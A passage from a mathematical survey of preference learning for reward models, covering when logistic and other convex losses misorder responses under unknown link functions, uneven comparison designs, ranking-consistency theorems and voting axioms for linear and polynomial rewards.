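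No method could have recovered the order of A and B from these data, so the error is not specific to these losses. Suppose instead that A's true reward is 1.5 and the link has Φ(1) = 0.8 and Φ(1.5) = 0.9. Then B, with a reward of 2, is better than A. But every compared pair has the same η as before, so the data look identical and any method must give the same answer in both cases. We can infer only that A's lead over X is larger than Y's lead over X, because 0.9 is greater than 0.8. To place A relative to B, we would also need to know whether A's lead is more than twice Y's, which depends on the shape of the link.

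If we knew the link, these three pairs would be enough to determine the order. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that, for a known link whose logarithm is strictly concave, the maximum-likelihood scores are unique up to an additive constant if finite best scores exist and a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. The logistic and probit links both meet the concavity condition. When the link is unknown, the order of two responses can remain undetermined even if such chains connect all the responses.

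### Adding the missing comparison

Suppose annotators also compare A with B, but only 5 times for every 100 comparisons of each other pair, and A wins 80% of the time. Now A beats B, B beats Y and Y beats X, which determines the whole ranking under any increasing link. A method that counted majorities would recover this ranking.

Minimizing the logistic loss still wrongly places B above A. With a weight of 0.05 on the new pair, the fitted scores are 2.403 for A, 2.566 for B, 1.283 for Y and 0 for X. The comparisons between A and B pull their scores towards the correct order, but there are too few of them to outweigh the other three pairs. Placing A above B would make the predictions for the frequent pairs less accurate, which would raise the total loss by more than the better prediction for the rare pair would lower it.

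The order becomes correct once the weight on A–B is large enough, and the required weight differs between losses:

| Loss | A and B without A–B comparisons | Weight at which A overtakes B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.197 and 2.773 | 0.078 |
| Exponential | 1.099 and 1.386 | 0.115 |
| Hinge | 1 and 2 | 0.167 |
| Squared | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.222 |

We can find the logistic threshold from the conditions for a minimum. When A and B are tied, the model forecasts 50% for a pair that splits 80–20, so each A–B comparison pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.3. The other pairs must balance a total force of g = 0.3w. The forecast for A against X therefore rises to 0.9 + g, while the forecasts for B against Y and Y against X both fall to 0.8 − g. For A and B to be level, the odds in the first forecast must equal the square of the odds in the other two:

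(0.9 + g)/(0.1 − g) = ((0.8 − g)/(0.2 + g))².

This gives g = 0.0235 and w = 0.078, or roughly one A–B comparison for every 13 comparisons of each of the other pairs. The logistic loss has the lowest threshold of the four, but this ranking holds only for this example.

A developer could easily miss the error. At a weight of 0.05, A–B comparisons make up 1.6% of the data, so getting them wrong lowers the expected accuracy only from 83.3% to 82.3%. This is consistent with the calibration bound, which allows a loss of up to 10 points at the excess logistic risk of 0.005. The bound averages over pairs in proportion to how often annotators compare them, but a policy chooses among all the responses, however rarely annotators compared them. A DPO policy with these scores and β = 0.1 multiplies the reference policy's odds of B against A by about 5, when it should lower them.

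### When annotators compare every pair equally often

Defenders of convex losses can reply that the example depends on its lopsided design, in which A is compared only with the weakest response, while B gets its high score through an intermediate one. If annotators compare every pair equally often and each response's score is free to take any value, the fitted scores put all the responses in the correct order, whatever the increasing link. This holds for any differentiable loss φ that is strictly convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero, provided the total loss has a finite minimiser.

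To prove this, let

h(η, u) = ηφ′(u) − (1 − η)φ′(−u),

which is the slope of the expected loss on a pair with preference probability η and score difference u. At the minimum, changing one response's score can't lower the total loss, so for each response i,

Σ_j h(η_ij, s_i − s_j) = 0.

The proof needs h to be nondecreasing in u and nonincreasing in η. The first property holds because the loss φ is convex. The second holds because the derivative of h with respect to η is φ′(u) + φ′(−u), and neither term is positive, since φ never increases.

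Suppose A is better than B but s_A ≤ s_B. We can compare the two responses' sums term by term. For any third response D, an increasing link implies that A beats D at least as often as B does, so η_AD ≥ η_BD. Also, s_A − s_D ≤ s_B − s_D because s_A ≤ s_B. A's term for opponent D is therefore no larger than B's, by the two properties of h.

The remaining terms compare A and B with each other. A's term is h(η_AB, s_A − s_B). Since s_A − s_B is assumed to be zero or negative, this term is at most h(η_AB, 0) = (2η_AB − 1)φ′(0), which is negative because η_AB is above one half. B's term is the exact opposite, so it is positive. When all the terms are added, A's sum is strictly smaller than B's. But both sums must be zero, so the assumption that s_A ≤ s_B was false and A's score is higher.

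In the four-response example, suppose Φ(2) is 0.886, as it would be for the careless annotators described above. If they compare all six pairs equally often, the logistic fit puts A at 3.12, B at 2.07, Y at 1.04 and X at 0. This order is correct, and the spacing is close to that of the true rewards, even though the link is still wrong.

The theorem covers the logistic and exponential losses. The squared loss increases beyond u = 1, so it falls outside the stated conditions, but the proof still works for it because φ′(u) + φ′(−u) is always −4. The hinge loss is neither strictly convex nor smooth, and it can give two responses the same score even when one is preferred. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 89% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the hinge loss puts A and B both 1 above C. Raising A's score would reduce the loss on A–B by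 less than it would increase the loss on A–C.

It also matters that the loss has a finite minimiser. Noothigattu and colleagues show that when the link is strictly increasing and continuous, the maximum-likelihood loss has one only if every way of splitting a connected set of responses into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. Unlimited data from annotators who sometimes err always meet this condition, but a small dataset may not.

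The proof still works without equal counts, as long as A and B are compared with the same mix of other responses. Suppose the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution p, as in the setting of Wills and colleagues. Pairs then appear in proportion to p(i)p(j), so pairs of common responses appear more often than pairs of rare ones. Dividing the condition for response i by p(i) leaves a weight of p(j) on each opponent j. Each third response therefore has the same weight in the conditions for A and B, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

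### Why three responses are not enough

With three responses and an increasing link, a similar argument rules out a reversal however uneven the comparisons are. Call the responses A, B and C, and suppose A is better than B but A's fitted score is no higher than B's. The comparisons between A and B then pull A's score up and B's score down. The pulls on each fitted score must cancel, so the comparisons with C pull A's score down and B's score up.

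Comparisons with C can lower A's score only if the fitted gap between A and C is larger than the ideal gap, meaning the gap that would fit that pair best on its own. They can raise B's score only if the fitted gap between B and C is smaller than the ideal gap for that pair. A beats C at least as often as B does, so A's ideal gap is at least as large as B's. A's fitted gap must therefore be larger than B's, which puts A above B and contradicts the assumption. If annotators never compare one of the pairs, the other two fit exactly and the order is again correct.

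The argument depends on A and B having the same single opponent besides each other. With a fourth response, they can have different opponents, as in the example, where A was compared with X and B with Y. So four is the smallest number of responses for which a wrong link function and uneven comparisons can reverse an order.

### Win rates and the Borda count

For the logistic loss there is a shorter route to the equal-comparison result, and it also shows what happens when no link exists. With equal weights, the condition for a minimum is

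Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j η_ij.

Once we add the constant ½ for comparing a response with itself, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of s_i for every response. So the scores rank the responses from highest to lowest average win rate. Average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every opponent a voter ranks below it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this for Bradley–Terry training with unrestricted scores and uniformly sampled pairs. They add a small penalty on large scores so that a finite minimum always exists. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves their theorem again without the penalty. A better response has a higher average win rate under any increasing link, so the fitted order is correct.

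Siththaranjan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from an assumption about the noise in annotators' judgements. If every response's perceived utility is its average utility plus independent noise from a common distribution, the learned order matches the order of average utility. The noise distribution can have almost any shape, as long as small differences in utility change the choice probability. This result amounts to a version of the equal-comparison theorem for the logistic loss.

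Noothigattu and colleagues give a third proof, which doesn't use derivatives. They call a ranking Pareto efficient if it places A at least as high as B whenever A wins most of its comparisons with B and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other opponent. If a fit put B above A in such a case, swapping their scores would increase the likelihood, so the fit wasn't the best one. The argument works for any strictly increasing link that the developer assumes.

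The two conditions refer to raw counts. With enough data, a better response satisfies both when annotators compare every pair equally often and their link is strictly increasing. In the four-response example, the second condition fails because annotators never compared A with Y, so A has no wins over Y, while B has many.

### Reversals that have another cause

Noothigattu and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood can contradict majority preferences even when those preferences form a clear ranking. In their example, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities rank a first, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first, with scores of 0.316 for b, 0 for a and −1.256 for c.

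Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, say that such results depend strongly on unequal numbers of comparisons. Their counterexamples concern linear reward functions, which can contradict majorities even when the counts are equal. In this example, though, equalising the counts doesn't restore the majority order. With the same percentages, a's win rates then add up to 1.2 and b's to 1.31, so the logistic fit still ranks b first.

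The reversal persists because a beats c only 60% of the time, while b beats c 91% of the time. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no increasing link can produce them and the theorem doesn't apply. Ranking b first is arguably reasonable, since b loses narrowly to a and beats c far more often than a does.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, study the same pattern in games. The Elo rating used in chess is a logistic score. In their example, player 1 beats each of two others with probability γ, player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, and all pairs have equal weight. When γ and δ are both above one half, the correct order is 1, 2, 3, but Elo puts player 2 first when γ is near one half and δ is near 1. By the win-rate rule, this happens exactly when 3γ < 1 + δ, for example when γ =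 0.6 and δ = 0.9. The inequality requires γ < δ, which means player 1 beats player 3 less often than player 2 does. No increasing link allows this if player 1 scores higher than player 2.

These failures aren't rare if win rates can take any values. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled win rates for three alternatives uniformly, subject to clear majorities for a over b, a over c and b over c. The Bradley–Terry fit broke the majority order in 16.6% of cases. Under the win-rate rule with equal counts, the share is exactly one sixth. In all of these cases, the response that the majority prefers does worse than its rival against the third response, so no increasing link is compatible with them.

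A logistic fit with unrestricted scores can reverse a majority preference in two ways. First, the preferences may not fit any link function, in which case a reversal can occur with only three responses, even if every pair is compared equally often. Second, a link function may fit the preferences but differ from the logistic, which can cause a reversal only if there are at least four responses and some pairs are compared more often than others. Someone who finds a reversal in real data would need to know which of these happened, because collecting more balanced comparisons fixes only the second.

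### Which designs are balanced enough

The theorem therefore applies when developers sample both responses to a prompt independently from the same model and have annotators compare every sampled pair, because this design has the product form the theorem assumes. If developers choose pairs differently, for instance by matching each model only with its closest competitors, different responses are compared with different opponents and the guarantee no longer applies.

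Pukdee and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which the data have no curl by construction. Suppose a developer draws the preferred response from a "good" generator with distribution p₊ and the rejected one independently from a "bad" generator with distribution p₋. The Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, with a score of log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)) for each response. The fitted order is the order of these ratios, so its quality depends on how good the generators are. This result requires the two draws to be independent. If the developer instead creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two responses are dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong for the data.

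They also propose a measure, connectivity, of how well a comparison design covers the responses that matter. Connectivity is low when two reward models can nearly agree on all the training pairs and still disagree about the responses in the test set. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose comparisons. Models trained on the two datasets with the lowest connectivity were 74.0% and 74.8% accurate, compared with 78.4% and 82.2% for the other two.

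The two weakest datasets also concentrate on safety, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of subject matter. It doesn't test for a wrong link either. The reversal in the four-response example could occur even with high connectivity, because connectivity measures how precisely the comparisons determine the scores when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. To detect a wrong link, a developer needs comparisons that close a loop, such as those between A and B, and enough of them to see that the log-odds don't add up.

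## Ranking theory's proofs that convex losses fail

The logistic loss can put two responses in the wrong order when the link is wrong and the comparisons are uneven, which raises the question of whether another convex loss would do better. Researchers working on learning to rank, the problem of ordering search results or recommendations, had already asked a similar question and mostly reached negative answers. Their problem resembles preference learning, with a query in place of the prompt and documents in place of the responses. However, their theorems also cover preferences that no increasing link can produce, so the implications for preference optimisation depend on whether the proofs rely on such preferences.

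### The pairwise disagreement loss

In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) represent each annotator's feedback as a graph. Each item is a node, and an arrow from i to j means the annotator prefers i to j. The arrow's weight is the penalty for getting that pair wrong. An annotator may draw arrows for only a few pairs, and one annotator's arrows never form a cycle. The model gives each item a score and sorts the items by score. The pairwise disagreement loss is the total weight of the arrows that the resulting order contradicts.

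Let a_ij be the average weight of the arrow from i to j over all annotators. The expected loss of a ranking is the sum of a_ij over all pairs in which the ranking puts j above i. In ordinary comparison data, each annotator draws one arrow of weight 1. If w_ij is the share of comparisons that are between i and j, then a_ij = w_ij η_ij and a_ji = w_ij(1 − η_ij), and the expected loss is the share of comparisons that the ranking gets wrong. This is the 0-1 loss with the extra requirement that all the predictions come from a single ranking.

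The theorems below assume unlimited data and let every item's score take any value.

### Why the best ranking can be hard to find

If majorities form a cycle, every ranking contradicts at least one of them. When each majority is drawn as a weighted arrow, the best ranking contradicts the arrows with the least total weight. Finding that ranking is equivalent to the feedback arc set problem, which asks for the set of arrows with the least total weight whose removal leaves a graph with no cycles. The two problems match because removing the arrows that point backwards in a ranking breaks every cycle. Feedback arc set is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that seem to have none, and would prove that P = NP.

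Duchi and colleagues use this to argue against convex surrogates. Algorithms can minimise most convex functions to high accuracy in polynomial time. High accuracy is enough because there are finitely many rankings, and a consistent surrogate must give the best one once its risk is close enough to the minimum. Minimising a tractable convex surrogate that was consistent for all preferences would therefore solve feedback arc set in polynomial time, so no such surrogate exists unless P = NP.

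This argument doesn't apply when an increasing link generated the choices, because majorities then never form a cycle. Anyone who knows the majorities can find the best ranking by repeatedly picking an item that loses to none of those remaining. This method works even without a link, as long as the majorities form no cycle. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator*, criticise the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models for imposing strong stochastic transitivity, and build an estimator on the weaker condition that majorities are transitive.

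### Failure when there is little noise

Duchi and colleagues then asked whether convex losses at least work when the best ranking is easy to find. They subtract opposing preferences and draw an arrow from i to j with weight a_ij − a_ji if this is positive. They call the data low-noise if, whenever arrows run from i to j and from j to k, there is also an arrow from i to k that weighs at least as much as the other two combined. This rules out cycles and ensures that every chain of preferences agrees with the direct comparison of its ends. For comparison data, an arrow's weight is w_ij(2η_ij − 1), so the condition depends on the comparison design as well as on the annotators.

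Their theorem covers losses that sum h(weight)·φ(s_i − s_j) over an annotator's arrows, where φ is convex and h turns the arrow's weight into a weight in the loss. No such loss is consistent, even on low-noise data. The 2010 version requires h to be continuous and increasing and puts a mild condition on how φ grows. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) drops these requirements and assumes only that h(0) = 0. It also proves that demanding a larger score gap for stronger preferences, by using φ(s_i − s_j − h(weight)) instead, doesn't make the loss consistent.

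One example in the 2010 proof uses three items to show how the failure happens. Item 1 beats item 2 in 25% of all comparisons, item 2 beats item 3 in 1%, item 1 beats item 3 in 50%, and item 3 beats item 1 in the remaining 24%. The arrows 1→2, 2→3 and 1→3 have weights of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.26, so the data only just meet the low-noise condition, and the best ranking is 1, 2, 3.

Suppose a convex loss had its minimum at scores in this order. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a force g(u) = −φ′(u), where u is the winner's score minus the loser's. Since φ is convex, the force never increases with u. The forces on item 2 balance only if

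0.25 g(s1 − s2) = 0.01 g(s2 − s3),

so g(s2 − s3) is 25 times g(s1 − s2). Now consider item 1. Its losses to item 3 push it down with a force of 0.24 g(s3 − s1). Since s3 − s1 is negative and s2 − s3 is positive, g(s3 − s1) is at least as large as g(s2 − s3), and the downward force is at least 6 g(s1 − s2). Item 1's wins push it up with a force of 0.25 g(s1 − s2) + 0.5 g(s1 − s3), which is at most 0.75 g(s1 − s2). The two can't balance. (The force g(s1 − s2) must be positive, since otherwise nothing would offset item 3's wins over item 1.)

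With the logistic loss, the fitted scores are 0.79 for item 1, −2.47 for item 2 and 0 for item 3. Item 2 scores below item 3 despite winning every comparison between them, because its few wins over item 3 don't offset its many losses to item 1. This misordering lowers accuracy from 76% to 75%.

No increasing link could have produced these choices. Item 1 always beats item 2, so it should beat item 3 at least as often as item 2 does. But item 2 always beats item 3, while item 1 beats item 3 only 68% of the time. The three-item construction in the 2010 paper always has this feature, so the proof as it stands does not cover annotators who follow a link.

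### The same failure under an increasing link

With four responses, a convex loss can fail on low-noise data even when the choices do follow an increasing link. Suppose the rewards are A = 2, B = 1.5, C = 1 and D = 0, and annotators mostly overlook small differences but notice large ones:

| Pair | Reward difference | η | Comparisons | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 0.55 | 50 | 5 |
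| A against C | 1 | 0.60 | 200 | 40 |
| C against D | 1 | 0.60 | 200 | 40 |
| B against D | 1.5 | 0.85 | 100 | 70 |
| A against D | 2 | 0.90 | 100 | 80 |

The last column is proportional to the weights of the arrows. The arrow from A to D weighs 80, which equals the 80 on the path through C and exceeds the 75 on the path through B, so the data are low-noise. Yet the logistic loss wrongly ranks B above A, scoring B at 1.48, A at 1.39, C at 0.70 and D at 0. The squared loss makes the same mistake by a smaller margin.

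The direct comparisons put A 2.20 above D on the logistic scale. But A only narrowly beats C, and C only narrowly beats D, which under a logistic link would put A just 0.81 above D. The fitted gap falls between these two values. B has no comparisons with C, so the misleading indirect estimate through C affects B much less. Correcting the order would take about 90 comparisons between A and B, rather than 50.

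The earlier four-response example failed for the same reason, but its data weren't low-noise because some direct comparisons were missing. Here direct comparisons confirm every path, and the loss still fails. So the low-noise result carries over to preference optimisation, but only with more than three responses. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the equal-comparison theorem rules out this failure for losses such as the logistic.

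### What restores consistency

Duchi and colleagues found a convex loss that does work on low-noise data. For each arrow from i to j it charges a_ij(s_j − s_i), so it rewards larger gaps without limit, and it adds a penalty on large scores to keep them finite. If the penalty is ν times the sum of squared scores, setting the slope to zero gives

s_i = (1/2ν) Σ_j (a_ij − a_ji).

In comparison data, each response's score is therefore proportional to its total wins minus its total losses. Duchi and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent exactly when the favoured item in every pair has the higher net total, and that low-noise data always meet this condition. In the example above, the net totals are 125 for A, 65 for B, 0 for C and −190 for D, which gives the correct order.

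They tested the loss on 100,000 film ratings, training linear models on pairs of films rated by the same user and weighting each pair by the difference in ratings. This weighting makes the data low-noise. With 160,000 training pairs, models trained with their loss had an average pairwise loss of 0.461 on test data, compared with 0.474 for models trained with either the hinge or logistic loss. The improvement was small but appeared at every training size they tried.

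The linear loss can also fail, by ranking a response higher just because it was compared more often. Suppose A beats B in 80% of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 80% of 100. A's wins minus losses come to 6 and B's to 54, so the linear loss ranks B first. The logistic loss fits both pairs exactly and gets the order right. Because nobody compared A with C, these data don't meet the low-noise condition. Most pairs of language model responses also go uncompared, so there is little reason to expect the condition to hold for them.

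Convex losses can also be consistent for discounted cumulative gain, a standard search measure that gives more credit for placing relevant items near the top, if annotators give every item a relevance grade. The best ranking for this measure sorts the items by the average of a function of their grades, which a model can learn by regression. Duchi and colleagues point out that complete grades are expensive to collect and hard to trust, since web users typically click on only one or two results. Their 2013 paper therefore proposes combining partial judgements from several people into a more complete structure, such as a list or a set of scores, before applying the loss. This requires many judgements of the same query, which preference datasets rarely have.

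Other researchers questioned how far the negative theorem applies in practice. A 2012 reply, *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space*, called the theorem surprising given how well pairwise methods work, and argued that its conclusion depends on the assumptions about the data. Rajkumar and Agarwal, in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, prove that Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood reaches an optimal ranking under a condition strictly more general than the Bradley–Terry model. They also call this condition "low-noise", but it can't be the same as Duchi and colleagues' low-noise condition, because the logistic loss fails under theirs.

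### No convex loss works if the model sorts scores

The theorems so far concern losses built from score differences, and the NP-hardness argument assumes P ≠ NP. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari removed both restrictions in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (2012). They prove that if a model learns one score per item and sorts by score, no convex function of the scores is calibrated for pairwise disagreement, however the loss combines them. The result holds even for three items.

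Their proof uses the fact that the near-minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose 20% of annotators rank the items (1, 2, 3), and the other 80% say only that they prefer item 3 to item 1. The rankings (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) then tie for the lowest expected loss, at 0.4. A tiny change in the proportions of judgements could make either ranking the unique best, so a calibrated loss must have near-minimisers that produce each one.

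Along the straight line from scores that give the first order to scores that give the second, item 2 starts above item 3 and ends below it, so at some point they tie. Sorting can break this tie either way, and a loss is calibrated only if both results are optimal. If item 1 is below the tied pair, one of the results is 3, 2, 1, which has a loss of 0.6. If item 1 is above them, one is 1, 2, 3, which has a loss of 0.8. If all three tie, sorting can produce any order. In every case the convex loss allows a ranking that isn't optimal.

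The example relies on a cycle in which item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3 and item 3 beats item 1. An increasing link rules out such cycles. Without cycles, two optimal rankings can disagree only about pairs that no chain of majorities puts in order, and the scores can pass through a tie between such items without leaving the set of optimal rankings. The proof for pairwise disagreement therefore doesn't show that every convex loss fails when a link exists.

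Calauzènes and colleagues prove the same result for two search measures, where the failure doesn't come from cycles. One is average precision. For each relevant item, it takes the share of relevant items among those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. Suppose 8 in 13 users want items 1 and 2, and the other 5 want only item 3. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 both have the highest expected average precision, 0.744. Putting item 3 in the middle lowers it to 0.705, but a convex loss minimized by scores for both of the best orders is also minimized by some scores that put item 3 in the middle. The majority preferences here are consistent, with items 1 and 2 level and both ahead of item 3. A guarantee about ordering pairs therefore doesn't extend to every measure of a ranking's quality.

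Giving up convexity can leave training stuck in local minima. Usunier and Calauzènes show in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* that whenever some convex method is consistent for a model that sorts scores, a regression-based method is too. When regression isn't consistent, any consistent surrogate has non-trivial local minima for some data.

### How many functions a convex loss needs

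A model can also produce a ranking without sorting one score per item. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) allows any rule for turning a model's outputs into a prediction. It defines the convex calibration dimension of a target loss as the smallest number of outputs for which some convex surrogate is calibrated. The dimension is 1 for predicting a star rating with a penalty equal to the distance from the true rating, and n − 1 for picking the right class out of n under the 0-1 loss.

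For pairwise disagreement over r items, the dimension is at most r(r − 1)/2 and at least two less than that, so ten items need between 43 and 45 outputs. The upper bound holds because the difference in expected loss between any two rankings depends only on the net weights a_ij − a_ji, and there is one for each pair. A model can learn these weights by least squares and then search for the best ranking. *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Low-Rank Loss Matrices* constructs surrogates of this kind for pairwise disagreement and several other ranking measures.

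The lower bound comes from counting equations. Suppose annotators are equally likely to give every preference graph, so all rankings tie. If the surrogate has d outputs, its minimum must satisfy d equations, each setting the slope in one direction to zero. These equations are linear in the probabilities of the graphs. Any other distribution that satisfies them has the same minimising outputs, and so gets the same predicted ranking. If d is too small, we can change the probabilities so that the equations still hold and the prediction stays the same, but the best ranking changes.

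With four items or fewer, the lower bound is no larger than the number of items, so it adds nothing to the result about sorting. The bound also requires calibration for every possible distribution of preference graphs. If an increasing link generates the choices, r rewards determine the best ranking, and many of the changes the proof relies on can't occur.

A general preference model takes two responses together, so one network can produce a separate number for each of the 45 pairs among ten responses and avoid the limit of one score per response. With a calibrated loss, the model can predict the majority preference for every compared pair, but those predictions still have to be turned into a ranking. If the majorities are consistent and the model has made a prediction for every pair, ranking the responses by their number of predicted wins is enough. If the majorities form cycles, the feedback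 arc set problem arises again at the prediction stage. A computer can still find the best ranking of ten responses by brute force, but this becomes impractical as the number of responses grows.

### How much an inconsistent loss still guarantees

Minimising an inconsistent loss can still give near-optimal results, whatever the data. *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* (Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin, 2018) defines a surrogate as consistent up to level η (unrelated to the preference probability) if minimising it guarantees a target loss within η of the best possible for any data. Ordinary consistency is the case η = 0.

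They studied a quadratic surrogate for average precision. When the model learns one score per item and sorts five items, the level is about 0.08, so even with unlimited data the average precision could be that far below the best. In their numerical bounds, this gap grows with the number of items. The consistent version learns a number for every pair of items as well as for every item, but finding its predicted ranking means solving a quadratic assignment problem, a type that is usually NP-hard.

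Besides making prediction easy, the inconsistent version can, according to the bounds, reach a permitted error with less precise minimisation of the surrogate, provided that error is sufficiently far above η. A model may therefore learn faster with the inconsistent loss if its developer accepts an error of that size. These results are for average precision and a quadratic loss, so they don't bound the errors of DPO. In the four-response example above, the reversal lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, because it affects only the 50 comparisons between A and B, where annotators were nearly evenly split.

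## Limited reward models, where convex losses can fail or succeed whatever the link

The examples so far let each response take any score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the prompt and response, using the same weights θ for every response. In the simplest version, a linear reward, a frozen language model turns each response into a feature vector x, and the reward is the weighted sum θ·x. Changing θ to fit one pair better also changes the score differences of many other pairs, and can make the fit to them worse even if they have no response in common with the first pair.

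Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only two of their six possible rankings, because a positive weight ranks them in one direction and a negative weight in the other. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) use this example and show that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless the feature vectors line up in a special way. With more than d + 1 responses, some rankings are impossible.

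### Unanimous and majority preferences

Ge and colleagues study linear rewards with tools from voting theory. Each annotator is a voter with a weight vector of their own, and ranks the responses by the reward it gives. The voters may want different things, so there may be no true reward to recover. Instead, Ge and colleagues ask whether the fitted reward meets two conditions, which they call axioms:

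- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers A to B, the fitted reward puts A above B.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can produce that ranking, the fitted reward produces it.

If all annotators share one linear reward and an increasing link, the majority ranking is the order of the true rewards. Pairwise majority consistency then means ordering every pair correctly. Pareto optimality seems much weaker, since it only concerns pairs on which all annotators agree. With unrestricted scores and equal numbers of comparisons, the logistic loss satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher average win rate.

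### How a fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove that linear rewards can fail both axioms under almost any convex loss. In the notation used here, their Theorem 3.1 covers every convex φ that takes a value below φ(0) and is either non-increasing or strictly convex. This includes the logistic, exponential, hinge and squared losses, but excludes losses with a minimum at zero.

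The proof starts with three responses, whose feature vectors are a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Suppose 60% of voters rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. Every pair then splits 60–40. The logistic loss on any single pair is smallest at a score gap of 0.405, but the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two. The total loss is smallest when the scores are evenly spaced at 2t, t and 0, where σ(t) + σ(2t) = 1.2, which gives t = 0.27. Since a scores 2θ1 + θ2 and b scores θ1 + θ2, the only weights that produce these scores are (0.27, 0).

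So the second feature gets no weight. Ge and colleagues then create a pair of responses for which it matters by giving each response a near-copy, for example a′ = (1.9, 1), b′ = (0.9, 1) and c′ = (−0.1, 0.05). The majority has weights (0.25, 1) and ranks the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The minority has weights (−1, 0) and ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Both groups prefer c′ to c, the majority for its higher second feature and the minority for its lower first feature.

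The copies move the fit only slightly. The logistic loss now has its minimum at weights of about (0.22, 0.09), which put the reward of c′ 0.018 below that of c, even though every voter prefers c′ to c. The fitted reward therefore fails to reproduce the majority ranking, which the weights (0.25, 1) would have produced.

To put c′ above c, θ2 would have to be more than twice θ1. The gap between b and c would then be more than three times the gap between a and b, even though voters split 60–40 on both. The unanimous pair has too little influence to force this, because c and c′ are so close together that changing the weights hardly changes the loss on that pair. For other losses, Ge and colleagues choose a suitable split of voters and move the copies closer until the reversal is certain. (Their proof gives the majority's weights as (1, 1), which would actually rank c above c′. Nasipuri and colleagues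 note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it saves the theorem. Weights like the (0.25, 1) used here do the job.)

No increasing link could describe these voters as a group. Everyone prefers c′ to c, and most prefer a to c′, so under an increasing link a would have to beat c every time. But a beats c only 60% of the time. The theorem therefore covers fitting a linear reward to voters who disagree, but not the case where annotators share a reward and only the link is unknown.

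### Long comparisons outweigh short ones

A reversal can occur without any disagreement if the size of the weights is limited. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with one voter and three responses. The voter's weights are (0.1, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter's rewards are 0.1 for a, 0.009 for c and 0 for b, so the ranking is a, c, b. We then fit a linear reward with the logistic loss, but require θ to have length 1.

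Two of the three comparisons, a against b and a against c, have feature differences about 1 unit long that point almost exactly along the first feature. The third, b against c, has a difference only 0.014 long. Getting it right or wrong barely changes the loss, so the fit puts nearly all of the weight vector's fixed length on the first feature. The best weights are about (1, 0.004), which rank c below b. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed length as a budget, and comparisons whose feature differences are longer or point in a common direction have more influence on how the model allocates it.

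Without the limit, this voter's choices would cause no trouble. The loss could approach zero only if θ ordered all three pairs correctly and grew without bound. But a penalty on large weights would impose a similar limit, and so does disagreement. When voters split 60–40 on a pair, a very large gap in either direction is expensive, which keeps the weights finite. This is why Ge and colleagues' example fails even though it sets no explicit limit. (The tiny score differences in Mohri and Zhong's counterexample are their reason for requiring a margin.)

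### More flexible models

Using a more flexible reward model than a linear one does not rule out failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, there is a set of responses on which the fit fails both axioms. The theorem holds for every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with φ′(0) < 0, so it covers calibrated losses such as the logistic. More flexible models need larger counterexamples because they can give any scores to more responses. In two dimensions, Hollender and Kraiczy point out, a linear reward can give three responses any scores unless they lie on a line, so the smallest counterexample without a limit on the weights needs four.

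Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example with three voters and two features. Two voters care only about the first feature, and the third cares only about the second. The voters disagree about every pair of responses except c0 and c1, which are almost in the same place. Hollender and Kraiczy first find the best possible scores for the disputed pairs, with c0 and c1 tied. They then position the responses so that −x − y, where x and y are the two features, is the only polynomial of the permitted degree that produces those scores, up to an added constant. If c0 is slightly higher than c1 on both features, all three voters prefer c0, but the fitted reward ranks it lower because the polynomial falls when both features rise.

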